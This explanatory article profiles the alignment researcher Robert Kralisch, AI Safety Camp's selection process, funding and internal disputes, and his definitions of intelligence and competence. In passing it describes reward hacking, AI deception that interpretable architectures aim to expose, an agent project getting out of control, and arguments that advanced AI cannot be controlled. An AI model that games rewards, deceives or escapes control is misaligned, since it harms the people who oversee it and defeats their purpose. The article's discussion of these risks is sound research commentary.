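# Robert Kralisch's work at AI Safety Camp and his writing on agent foundations

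## Robert Kralisch's path from independent researcher to camp organizer

Robert Kralisch is an independent AI alignment researcher with a background in cognitive science. He is also one of the organizers of AI Safety Camp, an online programme in which small teams try out AI safety research. On his profile at LessWrong, the web forum where most of his writing appears, Kralisch says he evaluates and supports research projects for the camp, both technical projects and ones that take "conceptually sound approaches to AI Alignment". He also writes his own theory, much of it about what words like "intelligence" and "agency" should mean.

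Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend. Developers train a system on an objective they can write down or measure, which seldom captures everything they wanted. A capable system may satisfy the objective but defeat its purpose, even if it understands what the developers intended, because nothing in its training made it pursue that. When ordinary software has a fault, somebody notices and fixes it, but Kralisch worries mostly about systems so much more capable than people that nobody could fix them afterwards.

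Agent foundations is theoretical work on what agents, goals and intelligence are, meant to support the alignment of very capable systems. A typical question is how an agent can reason about a world that includes the agent and is far larger than it. Kralisch told Will Petillo in an interview about language models that he works mostly in this area and that he likes "deconfusion". He often feels that people in AI safety debates are not quite talking about the same thing, and he wants to settle the vocabulary before anyone decides which experiments to run. Such work is hard to check because definitions alone don't yield predictions.

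AI Safety Camp runs for about three months, from January to April. People with research ideas apply to lead projects. If the organizers accept an idea, they help turn it into a plan. The project lead then picks a team from the people who apply to join and guides its part-time work. Kralisch led a project at the eighth camp (AISC8) in 2023 and has helped run the camp since the tenth (AISC10).

### From *Superintelligence* to independent research

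Kralisch was finishing school and deciding what to study when the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that surpass human intelligence, came out in 2014. He told Petillo that much of the attraction was that the experts disagreed. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thought a single system might quickly improve itself far beyond human imagination, while the economist Robin Hanson expected many AI systems to join the economy gradually. Many people thought the subject wasn't worth discussing at all this century. Kralisch couldn't see why advanced AI should be impossible in principle, and he wanted to find out.

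He also took time to accept the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of any intelligence could have more or less any goal. Early on, he had come across arguments that a smarter AI might discover morality for itself or come to care about people. He now considers the thesis very important, but thinks intelligence and goals are slightly linked in practice, because some goals give a system more reason to learn about the world than others do, and the market influences which goals developers choose.

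Kralisch first studied computer science at university, dropped out, and later took up cognitive science. The courses did not address the problems he was reading about on LessWrong closely enough, so he taught himself, trying to work out from first principles what intelligence is and how to tell whether his answer was good.

Once he had a body of work, he asked people in the field for career advice. They recommended the Long Term Future Fund, which funds work on large-scale risks, provided he first made some connections. He took an introductory course, AI Safety Fundamentals, in 2021, as he recalls, met people there who could vouch for him, and started as an independent researcher. He had been doing this for two years when he spoke to Petillo, and the newest model he had used much by then was Claude 3, released in March 2024. He therefore started around 2022.

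### An early argument with Richard Ngo

In October 2021, Kralisch published his first LessWrong post, *Commentary on “AGI Safety From First Principles” by Richard Ngo*. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the researcher Richard Ngo had tried to make the most compelling case that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can) might threaten humanity's existence. Ngo thought that the older arguments fitted modern machine learning badly. Kralisch (2021) went through the report quotation by quotation. He agreed with much of it and commented only on the points where he disagreed.

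The most interesting of these concerns agency. Ngo argued that agency is a set of capabilities that training has to select for, so an AI might become extremely intelligent without becoming an agent. A language model could answer questions no human can answer and still not plan or want anything. Kralisch granted that such a system could exist, but pointed out that somebody could connect it to a system that pursues a goal. He imagined a mediocre stock-trading AI that consults a superintelligent oracle (a system that only answers questions) about how to maximize profit. Together they would amount to a superintelligent agent, with the trader's goal and the oracle's intelligence. He thought turning a competent question-answerer into a competent agent was far easier than building the question-answerer in the first place, so he was wary of pausing research on agentic systems while non-agentic ones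 advanced.

The warning has held up. By 2023 open-source developers were writing scripts that made language models act as agents, and another team at Kralisch's camp wrote a story about one such project getting out of control (AI Safety Camp, 2023). Agents of this kind are now ordinary products. Whether his advice follows is less clear, because the same fact is also a reason to go slower with the question-answerers.

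He also objected to one of Ngo's reasons for optimism. Ngo had argued that an AI would need to know its goals would survive retraining before it retrained itself. Because this is much the same problem human safety researchers already face, he thought people had a better chance of solving it before a misaligned system starts improving itself. Kralisch did not see how this followed. If the problem is easy, the AI will solve it quickly, and if it is hard even for the AI, that is a bad sign for people. The argument seems to hold only if the AI is a worse researcher than the human team. This is a good objection, but it leaves out that human researchers can begin years before any such system exists, so they could solve the problem first even if it is hard for everyone.

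Near the end, Kralisch commented on three ways Ngo had discussed to get AI systems that people can understand: tools for inspecting them, training that rewards them for transparency, and designs that are interpretable from the start. Kralisch preferred the training to the tools. He thought interpretable designs would "heavily inhibit competence", though perhaps not fatally. By March 2023, however, he was leading a team that worked on such designs.

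### The AISC8 team

Kralisch led one of the fourteen teams at the 2023 camp, his first time leading a research project. Anton Zheltoukhov coordinated the team and tried to connect its concepts to something the team could implement. Sohaib Imran worked on a prototype and on the theory of abstraction, and David Liu worked on preferences. Johnnie Pascalidis approached the subject from neuroscience and also looked for gaps in the team's reasoning. The five described their first month in *AISC 2023, Progress Report for March* (2023). Kralisch wanted people to explore separately and converge later, and he held many one-to-one meetings to keep their work connected. He estimated that the team moved at about three quarters of the pace he had aimed for.

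Kralisch, Zheltoukhov, Liu and colleagues wrote in *Introduction* (2023) that alignment research lacks clear frameworks for making progress, and that most well-regarded work aims to reduce confusion about either current AI systems or the concepts people use to discuss them. In response, they set out to evaluate two further frameworks, "Inherently Interpretable Architectures" and "Positive Attractors".

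An inherently interpretable architecture is an AI design that people can read from the outset. Most interpretability research instead tries to reconstruct what a finished neural network, whose inner workings nobody designed, computes. In *Inherently Interpretable Architectures*, Pascalidis, Kralisch, Imran and colleagues (2023) wanted separate modules for separate functions, so that a researcher could trace an output back to the part that produced it. They also wanted direct access to the reasoning. If a system computes in a structure that people can read, such as a graph, then any attempt to deceive them would have to appear in that structure. The team contrasted this with proposals in which a second AI reports on the first one's knowledge, where the report may mislead. They conceded that the underlying computations would probably be mathematical and need some translation, and that a system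 made to think in human language might lack the flexibility or precision for high performance.

Kralisch wrote the part on method, which is the most testable thing to come out of the project. Researchers start with a small system that they definitely understand and enlarge it a little. Before training it, they use theory to predict what it will learn and how quickly, given a known environment, objective and training time. If the test contradicts the prediction, they go back to the theory before enlarging the system further. The steps get smaller as the system approaches human abilities. The rule is meant to keep theory a step ahead of experiment, so that confusion can only grow by a limited amount at a time. Kralisch admitted that the standard for a successful prediction is negotiable. He also expected much of the predictive power to come from understanding the training data, perhaps more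 than from understanding the architecture.

At the end of the camp, the team judged this framework promising as a complement to existing interpretability research and named time as the main bottleneck. They wrote that the case for it gets stronger as researchers have more time to work rigorously and can safely automate more of the manual labour. The labour comes from building symbolic systems, which hold their knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. This makes them readable, but people have generally had to do much of the building by hand. Zheltoukhov noted in the March report that the old symbolic architectures had failed mostly because they would not scale. The team's best guess was a "neurosymbolic" hybrid, part neural network and part explicit symbols, which would only need to be competitive enough with mainstream systems to be relevant to them. So Kralisch's 2021 worry remained, and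 the team had mostly reduced how competent the system needed to be. Having enough time is also a demanding condition by Kralisch's own estimate, since he told Petillo that he had come to think an AI takeoff quite plausible within ten years.

The five team members judged the idea promising after three months of discussion, first-principles reasoning and reading. Their lead had a stake in the answer because he had already proposed an architecture of this type, the Prop-room and Stage Cognitive Architecture (PSCA). He aimed to put most of the prerequisites for the cycle of prediction and test in place during those months, and the team reported no results from such a cycle in its closing summary.

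Positive attractors fared worse. A positive attractor is a feature of an AI system, or of its training, that makes the system resist a broad range of harmful changes and pulls it back towards safe behaviour. Liu compared it to a vaccine rather than an antidote. His main example was the meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences. A smoker who wants to stop wanting cigarettes has one, and it puts some pressure on the craving. An AI might likewise have a standing preference against reward hacking, which means collecting the reward without doing the task, and so be less inclined to do it. Liu thought such features worth studying because the AI might then do most of the alignment work itself. He said he did not know whether meta-preferences would influence an AI's choices, and smokers who want to stop wanting cigarettes can still go on smoking.

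In its closing summary for AI Safety Camp, the team still saw promise in the positive attractors framework, possibly even a full solution to alignment. It didn't recommend the framework, because the idea could encourage fundamentally less safe research and distract people from a security mindset, the habit of assuming that any weakness in a system will eventually matter. In their *Introduction*, the five had argued that positive attractors might protect against failures nobody fully understands and might open up approaches that researchers would otherwise discard early. The second advantage is also a risk, because researchers sometimes discard an approach for being dangerous, and a safeguard they only half trust gives them an excuse to return to it. The team also suspected that the people most drawn to this agenda might not be as careful and accountable as it requires. They considered some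 projects safe, such as "checkpointing" during training to keep a model from taking unintended shortcuts, but wanted better standards of reasoning among researchers before anyone pursued the rest. Their reluctance deserves more trust than their favourable verdict, because people rarely decline to recommend half of their own project.

### Five posts in one night

After the 2021 commentary, nothing more appeared on Kralisch's LessWrong account until 29 April 2024, when he published five conceptual posts within 36 minutes: *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence*, *Referential Containment*, *Extended Embodiment*, *How are Simulators and Agents related?* and *The Prop-room and Stage Cognitive Architecture* (PSCA). Some of this material was at least a year old. He had included an essay on competence and intelligence, marked as work in progress, in the March 2023 progress report, and the PSCA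 had been the focus of the AISC8 project. In the PSCA post, he wrote that he doesn't strongly expect the design to work, but doesn't yet see where it has to fail. In July 2024 he added a long research discussion of the PSCA with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every later post on the account, up to April 2026, is about the camp.

The posts fit the three branches of research he names in his profile: conceptual clarity about agency, intelligence and embodiment; the search for cognitive architectures that are more interpretable by design; and simulator theory. Simulator theory treats a language model as a system that continues a scene by learned rules, and treats the characters in the scene as distinct from the model. On his page at Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, Kralisch adds that he wants strong agent foundations behind the architecture work, and mentions that he has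 engaged thoroughly with the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organization Yudkowsky co-founded.

In his profile, he also says he wants to work out how to design a cognitively powerful agent that does not become a "Superoptimiser" in the limit, that is, as its abilities keep growing. He doesn't define the term there, but in the interview he uses nearly the same word for the older picture of advanced AI, a system that optimizes so hard that researchers must ask how to aim and restrain it. The goal makes sense after his argument with Ngo. If anybody can turn a question-answerer into an agent, building question-answerers isn't enough, and somebody has to know how to make a powerful agent that stays within bounds.

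### Joining the organizers

Kralisch became an organizer between the end of April and late August 2024. He led the AISC8 team in 2023, which is sometimes mistakenly given as the year he became an organizer. On 29 April 2024, in AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, Linda Linsefors wrote that she and Remmelt Ellen had just run the ninth edition with a staff of two. On 23 August, Linsefors, Ellen and Kralisch (2024) invited new project leads to submit proposals for the tenth edition in *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp (Virtual Edition, 2025)*. That edition, which ran from January to April 2025 (AI Safety Camp, 2025), was the first he helped to run.

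Linsefors has since moved back to research, according to AI Safety Camp's fundraising page, and Ellen now describes himself as coordinating the programme with Kralisch. Ellen oversees the projects that campaign to stop or pause AI development, while Kralisch oversees the research projects. For the twelfth edition, the camp asks anyone with a question about AI safety research to write to Kralisch.

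## How AI Safety Camp chooses projects, what it produces and who pays for it

The camp's year begins in September, when people apply to lead projects. The invitation Kralisch posted for the 2026 edition repeats most of what Linsefors and colleagues wrote for 2025.

A prospective lead describes the project on a template. Anyone who applies on time gets at least one call with an organizer, and the organizer whose ideas best fit the project helps improve the plan. Former leads and a few other trusted people also comment. The organizers judge only the improved version, which for the 2026 edition was due three weeks after the first. In late October they publish the accepted projects and open applications to join the teams. Each lead then interviews applicants and settles on a team shortly before Christmas. After an opening weekend in January, the teams meet weekly and arrange their own working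 hours until April, when they present their work. Some teams carry on afterwards, though the organizers advise against committing to that at the start.

### Who gets to lead

AI Safety Camp listed four criteria for choosing projects for its 2026 edition. The first is a theory of change, an account of how the project would make the world safer if it succeeded. The plan must also suit a remote team with three months, so an ambitious applicant may have to set a smaller goal. The organizers also consider what harm the project could do. Their usual worry is that it would make AI more capable, and they reject any project they expect to help capabilities more than safety. Finally, they ask whether the applicant has the skill, commitment and time to avoid letting a team down.

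These criteria set a minimum, and projects that meet it don't compete with each other, Linsefors explained in the comments on *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, a funding case that Ellen published on Manifund in December 2024. Linsefors wrote that the organizers are strictest about harm and otherwise let leads explore what they believe in. Ellen added that they may accept a proposal they don't consider a priority if its theory of change makes sense under plausible assumptions. Acceptance is therefore weak evidence that the organizers think an idea will work. For the eleventh edition, Kralisch reviewed 31 proposals and accepted 19, according to AI Safety Camp.

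A research lead needs some research experience, but a year of a PhD, an earlier AI safety programme or an internship at a safety organization is enough. The idea can be somebody else's, as long as the lead understands it and cites the source. Every lead must take an active part in the project and give the camp at least ten hours a week. The invitation for the 2026 edition added that the lead of a project that tries to stop AI development must already have overseen the kind of work it involves, or have a solid plan to recruit teammates who have. For instance, somebody who wants to organize tech workers needs experience of organizing them.

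This is a low bar for running a research team, and Linsefors has defended it by comparing the camp with MATS, a selective full-time programme that pairs newcomers with well-known researchers. Such researchers are scarce, so MATS can't grow very much. The camp draws on little-known people who will gladly lead a project in exchange for help with it. She argued that they can manage because leading one planned project is easier than mentoring in general, and because they do much of the work themselves.

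The argument seems right, but it relies heavily on the plan. If the lead is inexperienced, the organizers' comments in September and October may be the only expert supervision the project gets. Linsefors wrote in 2024 that individual feedback was the camp's biggest bottleneck.

Since then, fewer people have shared the work. Each organizer can accept a project without the others' agreement, and they all then support it. Linsefors has left and Ellen is busy with the "Stop/Pause AI" projects, so Kralisch has a great deal of say over which research the camp hosts.

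The arrangement lets people with incompatible views run one programme. Ellen thinks nobody can make artificial general intelligence safe, and he worries that projects that assume otherwise will help companies make dangerous systems look safe. Linsefors thinks alignment is probably possible but needs more time, so she favoured both kinds of work. The camp hosted about five Stop/Pause projects in 2024 and in 2025, when it hosted roughly five times as many others. For 2026, the number of Stop/Pause projects doubled to ten.

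### What the tenth camp produced

The tenth edition received 405 applications, 65% more than the year before, for 32 projects. One project was close to Kralisch's own field. In it, Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, gave a talk nearly every week and met each of four students individually. They worked on the "tiling agents" problem of when an agent that can rewrite itself or build a successor will keep the properties that made it safe. A property tiles if an agent that has it will only make changes that preserve it. Two of the students, Paul Rapoport and Norman Hsia, became co-authors of Demski's paper on the approach, and Hsia and Roman Malov kept meeting Demski after the camp.

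Sohaib Imran, who had worked on Kralisch's team in 2023, led an experiment on how language models handle evidence. Bayes' theorem specifies how much a piece of evidence should change one's confidence in a claim. Imran's team built a dataset and a score, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, to measure how closely a model's changes in confidence follow the theorem. They tested models from five families and compared the scores with each model's size, training data and benchmark results. Larger and more capable models followed the theorem more closely. The team used only pre-trained models, which had not been trained further to act as chat assistants, so the result may not apply to the systems people use.

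The campaigning projects are harder to assess. A team of five worked for PauseAI, a volunteer movement that wants a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI. They had planned to write a strategy for increasing its active membership within six to twelve months, and reported having explored several ways to help the movement grow. Another team made short videos about AI companies and handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week for three months. By its own count, it talked to thousands of people. Neither team's summary gives a figure for people who joined or changed their minds.

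The teams wrote these summaries themselves, and we can't tell from them what would have happened without the camp. Demski had worked on self-modifying agents for years and might well have finished the paper anyway. The camp may have made a much larger difference for Rapoport and Hsia, but all the co-authors get the same credit in a list of outputs. Linsefors considers such lists a poor measure because most of the value lies in what participants learn. That is plausible for a training programme, and it means that the best evidence has to come from what participants did next.

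### What a new researcher costs

In the funding case, Ellen counted 43 jobs in AI safety taken by alumni, ten organizations they founded, and $1.4 million in grants to projects that began at the camp. About two thirds of the grant money went to two projects. A team from the eighth camp that wrote policy proposals for high-risk AI received $594,000, and a project from the seventh received $305,000. The second project, which Ellen leads with the researcher Anders Sandberg, is meant to show formally that people could not control artificial general intelligence.

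The job count also includes jobs the organizers wish alumni had not taken. They consider positions at OpenAI "net negative" and have serious concerns about the other leading laboratories. Ellen told a hesitant donor that alumni going to work at OpenAI and DeepMind was a reason not to donate.

Arb Research, a consultancy, made a preliminary estimate that the camp had spent between $12,000 and $30,000 for each new researcher. Its evidence came mostly from asking alumni what they thought of the camp and what they were doing now. The estimate depends on how many people became researchers because of the camp, which is very hard to know. Alumni have to guess what they would have done without it, and those who enjoyed the camp may be more likely to answer.

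Arb also had ties to the camp. The camp's organizers commissioned the evaluation, one person at Arb had taken part in early editions, and the organizers list Arb among the organizations that grew out of the camp. Arb gave the main job to Sam Holton, who had no connection with the camp, but Ellen still advised readers to treat the report with some skepticism.

The estimate is not absurd, though. The tenth edition had raised about $103,000 by December 2024. At Arb's estimated cost per researcher, it would need to produce three to nine researchers who would not otherwise have entered the field. That would be a few percent of participants if the camp were about the size of the ninth, which had 159. This calculation leaves out the participants' own time, much of which is unpaid.

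Alumni often describe a smaller effect than "new researcher" implies. On Manifund, JJ Hepburn credited the camp with bringing forward full-time work in AI safety by at least 18 months. Ariel Gil, whose work on AI standards began as a camp project, guessed a year or more. Lucius Bushnaq thought that without the camp he would have found a job in the field at least a year later, and plausibly never. The project he began at the sixth camp continued for two years on grants and then at Apollo Research, a safety organization. Gaining a year of someone's work can still be worth the money. Linsefors also mentioned a participant who regretted joining because they would have learned more by spending the time differently.

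### A programme short of money

In *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, Ellen and Linsefors (2024) announced that they were organizing the ninth edition without funds and would not do so again. It was the largest camp so far and had the smallest staff, just the two of them. By then, one private donor had given €5,000 and five others had offered $7,000, which would be returned unless another $21,000 came in. By the end of April, the appeal had raised just enough to pay both organizers for one more edition.

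The tenth edition received $65,500 from donors on Manifund, $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 from people who make small, fast grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund did not give the camp a main grant. In its feedback, it praised the project and explained that about a hundred projects were asking for money when other funding had shrunk.

For the eleventh edition, Ellen proposed four levels of funding. With $15,000, he and Kralisch would not run a full camp but could support ten projects and live on $18,000 each, using savings from earlier editions. With $40,000, they could pay themselves $30,500 each and host 25 projects. Another $30,000 would pay for a third organizer and bring the number of projects to 35. The highest level, $300,000, covered stipends of $1,500 for each lead and $1,000 for each team member, and Ellen expected to host 40 projects. Stipends would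 take up more than three quarters of this largest budget, and the camp's costs are low mostly because it pays participants little or nothing.

Ellen raised $45,115, enough for the two salaries. According to the September 2025 invitation, there was no money for stipends, and if a grant arrived, only participants living in low-income countries would receive stipends.

Large funders may have stayed away for several reasons. The camp does not suit Open Philanthropy, then one of the largest funders of AI safety work, because it has no university affiliation and doesn't select hard for promising young people. In a comment under *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, Ellen admitted that his online criticism of Open Philanthropy for supporting AI laboratories had not helped. He stood by the criticism but said he wanted to word such statements more carefully, since people could associate them with the camp.

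### The argument about Ellen

By January 2025, the fundraiser for the eleventh edition had raised $6,000 of the $15,000 minimum it needed by 1 February. Under the appeal on LessWrong, a former participant wrote that they could no longer support the camp because of Ellen's campaigns against AI art and for stopping AI. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agreed with the conclusion but not the reason. He thought stopping AI was a reasonable cause, but said Ellen made incomprehensible arguments and stated wrong things with great confidence. Otherwise, Habryka said, he would have considered filling the funding gap himself. His best guess was that the end of the camp would be slightly good, and he hoped somebody else would start something similar.

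Habryka also said that many people close to the camp thought it had got worse, and that in at least three or four conversations he had heard people hesitate to apply because of Ellen. He gave no examples of the decline, and Linsefors asked him in what way the programme had got worse. Applications had just risen by 65%, which counts against any large reputational effect but doesn't rule out that some of the strongest candidates stayed away.

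She replied that Ellen had not accepted any project she herself would have rejected, and that organizers have little to do with a project once it starts. If so, Ellen's opinions could hardly have lowered the quality of the projects. The defence is weaker against Habryka's other concern, which was culture. He thought it mattered who was in a position to shape a community, and a person can do that without choosing any projects.

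Bushnaq took Habryka's report seriously and said that details might change his mind. But he had been close to the camps and had heard nothing of the kind, and the recent editions still looked very good to him. He worried about how the camp would manage without Linsefors, but thought there was a good chance that Kralisch could fill the gap, citing Kralisch's technical knowledge and what he had heard about his first months as an organizer. Linsefors also vouched for Kralisch. She was less sure that anyone could replace Ellen, who had kept the programme running from the start and done nearly all the fundraising. She thought that unless somebody committed to the camp for the long term, it had about a one in two chance of closing in any given year.

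Ellen complained that Habryka had judged him without explaining why, and set out part of his case. He argued that a more intelligent machine needs more components that process information, and that the ways those components can affect each other and their surroundings multiply faster than the components do. He concluded that the side effects that something like natural selection can act on will outgrow those that any control system can detect and correct. Bushnaq had discussed this with him at length years earlier and was not convinced. The argument seems to need another step, because a control system only has to catch the dangerous effects, and engineers control many machines without modelling every interaction inside them.

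Ellen answered that Sandberg and two mathematicians were formalizing the argument at the tenth camp. Their plan had included constructing a mathematical proof, but by the end the team described its work as a first, exploratory step towards finding out which quantities matter and how fast the resources needed for control would grow. That is a respectable result for three months, but it does not settle the dispute.

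A milder criticism has probably influenced the camp more. Chris Leong, who took part in 2020 and later led a project, was grateful for both experiences and donated, but wanted the organizers to filter projects more because newcomers need to learn what a strong case for impact looks like. Linsefors replied that the organizers already required projects to make such a case. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, also made a small donation but hesitated to give much more because of the Stop/Pause projects and Linsefors's departure.

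### The eleventh and twelfth editions

In *AI Safety Camp 11*, published in November 2025, Kralisch announced the projects for the next camp, which was due to run from January to April 2026. His 19 research projects and Ellen's ten would make 29, four more than Ellen had promised for the money. One team, led by Ananthi Al Ramiah, worked on how to design mass movements for safe AI. Erik Leklem, a member of that team, wrote that the camp had been a big part of a decision to leave a US government career for AI safety. The organizers provisionally set the closing presentations for 24 to 27 April 2026 and expected to hold them at an online conference again. Teams from the previous edition had presented at MAISU, an unconference (a conference whose participants decide the programme).

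Funding had improved by then. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match donations up to $110,000, and the organizers planned to spend the matching money for the eleventh edition on stipends for people in low-income countries, team expenses and a $10,000 rise in salaries. They still lacked a third organizer.

For the twelfth edition, AI Safety Camp estimated its basic costs at up to $126,000, including salaries and up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. Funding beyond that, up to $180,000, would let the organizers plan further ahead and look for another colleague. They also promised to examine applicants' research assumptions more rigorously. This partly meets Leong's request, but it will take more of Kralisch's time unless they find another colleague.

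In late January 2026, AI Safety Camp's fundraising page on Manifund had 41 days left and showed no donations towards its $20,000 minimum. By 9 March, when Kralisch posted the fundraiser, the remaining matching money had fallen from $90,000 to $50,000. If donors had used up the difference, they had given about $40,000, worth $80,000 with the match. The matching offer had three weeks left. It remains unclear whether the twelfth edition got the rest of its money and is recruiting. On the camp's usual calendar, its leads would choose their teams in December 2026.

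## Intelligence, competence and a design for a readable mind

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gathered about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and people who build AI. Many of them describe an agent that interacts with an environment, succeeds at some goal and adapts when the goal or the environment changes. Legg and Hutter condensed this into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) treats their definition as one of several candidates.

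Kralisch thinks Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence actually defines competence. In *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence*, he imagines an agent that loses its legs. It can now achieve fewer goals in many environments, so by their definition it has become less intelligent, even though its cognitive abilities haven't changed. If we reject that conclusion, the ability to achieve goals must depend on something besides intelligence. Kralisch lists senses, limbs, processing speed and data storage as other factors, and he calls the overall ability to achieve goals Competence.

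This is a good argument against the sentence. It works less well against the mathematical version that Legg and Hutter gave in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). There, an agent π is a function that takes everything that has happened so far and returns the next action. An environment μ returns an observation and a reward. The agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. The chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it can only play chess.

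This formula treats an agent's legs as part of the environment, because the agent itself only outputs symbols such as "left" or "up". Removing the legs puts the same function into a different environment, and since the sum already covers all the environments, the score doesn't change.

The formula gives this answer only because it assumes a sharp boundary between the agent and its environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic" because they exist outside their environment and exchange only predefined signals with it. Kralisch is interested in embedded agents, which are part of their environment and much smaller than it. If a robot's memory chips fail, it makes different choices, and the formula may count the damage as lost intelligence, while Kralisch would count storage separately.

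Before Kralisch, the computer scientist John McCarthy separated thinking from the body by defining intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", a definition included in Legg and Hutter's collection. Kralisch wants to divide the computational part further. He doubts that there is a true answer to what intelligence is, and if competence turned out to have eight components, he would let people call any of them intelligence. He wants to keep the components apart so that researchers can ask what happens when only one changes, for example when an agent's processing speed doubles. In the comments, though, he admitted that he finds it hard to separate cognitive from noncognitive competence systematically, because the body also runs the cognition.

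### Companies and a talking stone

Some people say that companies are already superintelligent, so we can learn from them how to align superintelligent AI. Kralisch agrees that a company can be more competent than an individual in many domains, but points out that it interacts with the world very differently. A large company has thousands of eyes and hands and can be in many cities at once, so its advantage may not come entirely from intelligence.

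This seems right, but it doesn't make the analogy useless. People fear a superintelligent agent because of what it could do, and they may still learn something about how to restrain such an agent by studying a company that competently pursues the wrong goal.

One of Kralisch's thought experiments suggests that the distinction is also harder to maintain over time. In *Extended Embodiment*, he imagines a superintelligent stone that can perceive and talk but cannot move. While it lies on a beach, it can do almost nothing. Then a tribe finds it and takes it for a holy spirit, and people soon act as its arms, legs, eyes and ears. The stone can even leave some of the thinking to them. Kralisch asks whether its body is still the small original stone or is on the way to becoming the whole planet.

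His tentative answer is that an agent extends its body when it sets up "automated regulators", which pursue its goals with little supervision. Examples include trained helpers and a forest that the tribe has mapped and manages for food. He has not formalized this idea. If he is right, a sufficiently intelligent agent will extend its body to make up for abilities it lacks, such as walking. Intelligence and competence can differ greatly at a given moment, but a large advantage in intelligence will probably turn into competence as long as others listen to the agent.

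### Three levels of cognition

Kralisch describes cognition as the translation of observations into actions and distinguishes three levels of it. At level 1, the agent has a stored response, as in a lookup table. At level 2, which he calls Understanding, it runs a model that computes an action from its observations, perhaps along with memories and current preferences. Level 3, which he calls Intelligence, is any process that improves the models or itself, mostly by reducing prediction errors.

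A commuter who takes the usual train out of habit is at level 1. If the train is cancelled and the commuter works out another route from the map, that is level 2. If the commuter notices that trains usually run late on Mondays and plans differently from then on, that is level 3.

Legg and Hutter don't care which of these an agent uses. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up its answers in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter replied that an agent with a very high score can solve a huge range of problems, and that this is what matters, even if it uses a table. This disagreement goes deeper than the one about legs, because they wanted to measure what a machine can do, while Kralisch wants to know how it does it. Knowing how is more useful to somebody who has to predict the machine's behaviour when circumstances change. But Legg and Hutter came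 close to his view when they wrote that solving a difficult problem immediately is a matter of experience, and that intelligence seems to be the ability to learn quickly.

An agent whose models already fit its body and surroundings doesn't need Intelligence in Kralisch's sense as long as nothing unusual happens. One that can't learn at all will do just as well. An agent needs Intelligence when something changes, for instance when it goes blind in one eye or its hardware suddenly doubles in capacity. Kralisch wrote in 2024 that most AI systems had only levels 1 and 2 once people were using them, because their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, no longer changed. He made a partial exception for language models, which can write text that improves their own later answers.

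He also admits that the boundary between Understanding and Intelligence is somewhat ambiguous. An agent could improve itself without Intelligence if its existing models already included behaviour that leads to improvement. Intelligence is itself a translation of observations into actions, but the actions change the agent's own mind. He wrote little about a fourth level, learning how to learn, partly because he considers it dangerous to discuss in public.

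### The thorny tree

In the comments on *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence*, one reader imagined a hunter-gatherer who wants fruit high in a tree. Normally the hunter-gatherer climbs up and shakes the branches, but this tree has thorns. Through some mixture of thought and trial and error, they work out that they can knock the fruit down with a long branch from another tree. The commenter wanted Kralisch to connect level 3 with this kind of problem-solving, because it is probably what people most often call intelligence.

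Kralisch replied that level 2 might be enough. If the hunter-gatherer already has a general idea of knocking loose objects down, they can combine it with what they know about branches to solve a new problem without changing their models of the world. He thought this was a common case in which people see intelligence although the system has learned nothing, and he promised to revise the post to account for it.

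The reply is consistent, but it makes Intelligence much harder to detect. Kralisch had written that we can infer it from behaviour only by putting an agent into novel circumstances, and the thorny tree is a novel circumstance in which the agent may not need it. A second thorny tree would not help either, because the hunter-gatherer may have stored the answer. A researcher would need a problem that no combination of the agent's existing concepts can solve. Finding one requires knowing what those concepts are, which is a good reason to want a mind that people can read.

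The same commenter thought "intelligence" was the wrong word for level 3 because people use it for any cognitive ability, so they would have the wrong intuitions when Kralisch used it for a particular one. Kralisch's post was meant to reduce confusion, and he conceded that he should probably avoid the word for now, but he had not found another he liked.

Kralisch offered "crystallized intelligence" and "fluid intelligence" as alternative names for Understanding and Intelligence. The psychologist Raymond Cattell used the first term for acquired knowledge and the second for a flexible ability to deal with problems. The terms don't quite fit Kralisch's distinction, because getting the fruit down from a thorny tree seems a clear case of fluid intelligence, but he would put it under Understanding.

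Another commenter suggested "epistemic rationality", the ability to form accurate beliefs from experience. A person with a weak will, or a system that only watches the world and has no desire to change it, may achieve very little and still be highly intelligent. Kralisch agreed that the term matches level 3 very well and that level 3 doesn't require an agent.

He may have conceded too much, because Level 3 includes any process that makes the models better by some standard, and the better model is not always the more accurate one. An agent with little time may do better with a rough model that runs quickly. An agent also has to choose what to learn about, and the commenter replied that this choice is an action and so belongs to the pursuit of goals. Kralisch had not decided whether his concept of intelligence should include learning how to learn.

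### The Prop-room and the Stage

An embedded agent can't model everything around it, so it has to decide what to treat as one thing. In *Referential Containment*, Kralisch pictured the world as a graph of pieces of information (nodes) and the relationships between them (edges). He would divide it along the line that crosses the fewest edges, because this leaves the least to explain about how the two parts affect each other. An apple is easy to treat as one object because its parts stay together. After somebody cuts it, the halves are easier to treat as two, although they usually stay within a few metres of each other until they are eaten. When the agent zooms out, tightly connected parts of the graph "snap" together into single nodes.

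Computer scientists call such a division a minimum cut and can find one efficiently. On its own, the rule often cuts off a single loosely attached node, which is seldom useful. The result also depends on which relationships the agent puts into the graph, a choice Kralisch acknowledges is subjective and depends on what the agent needs.

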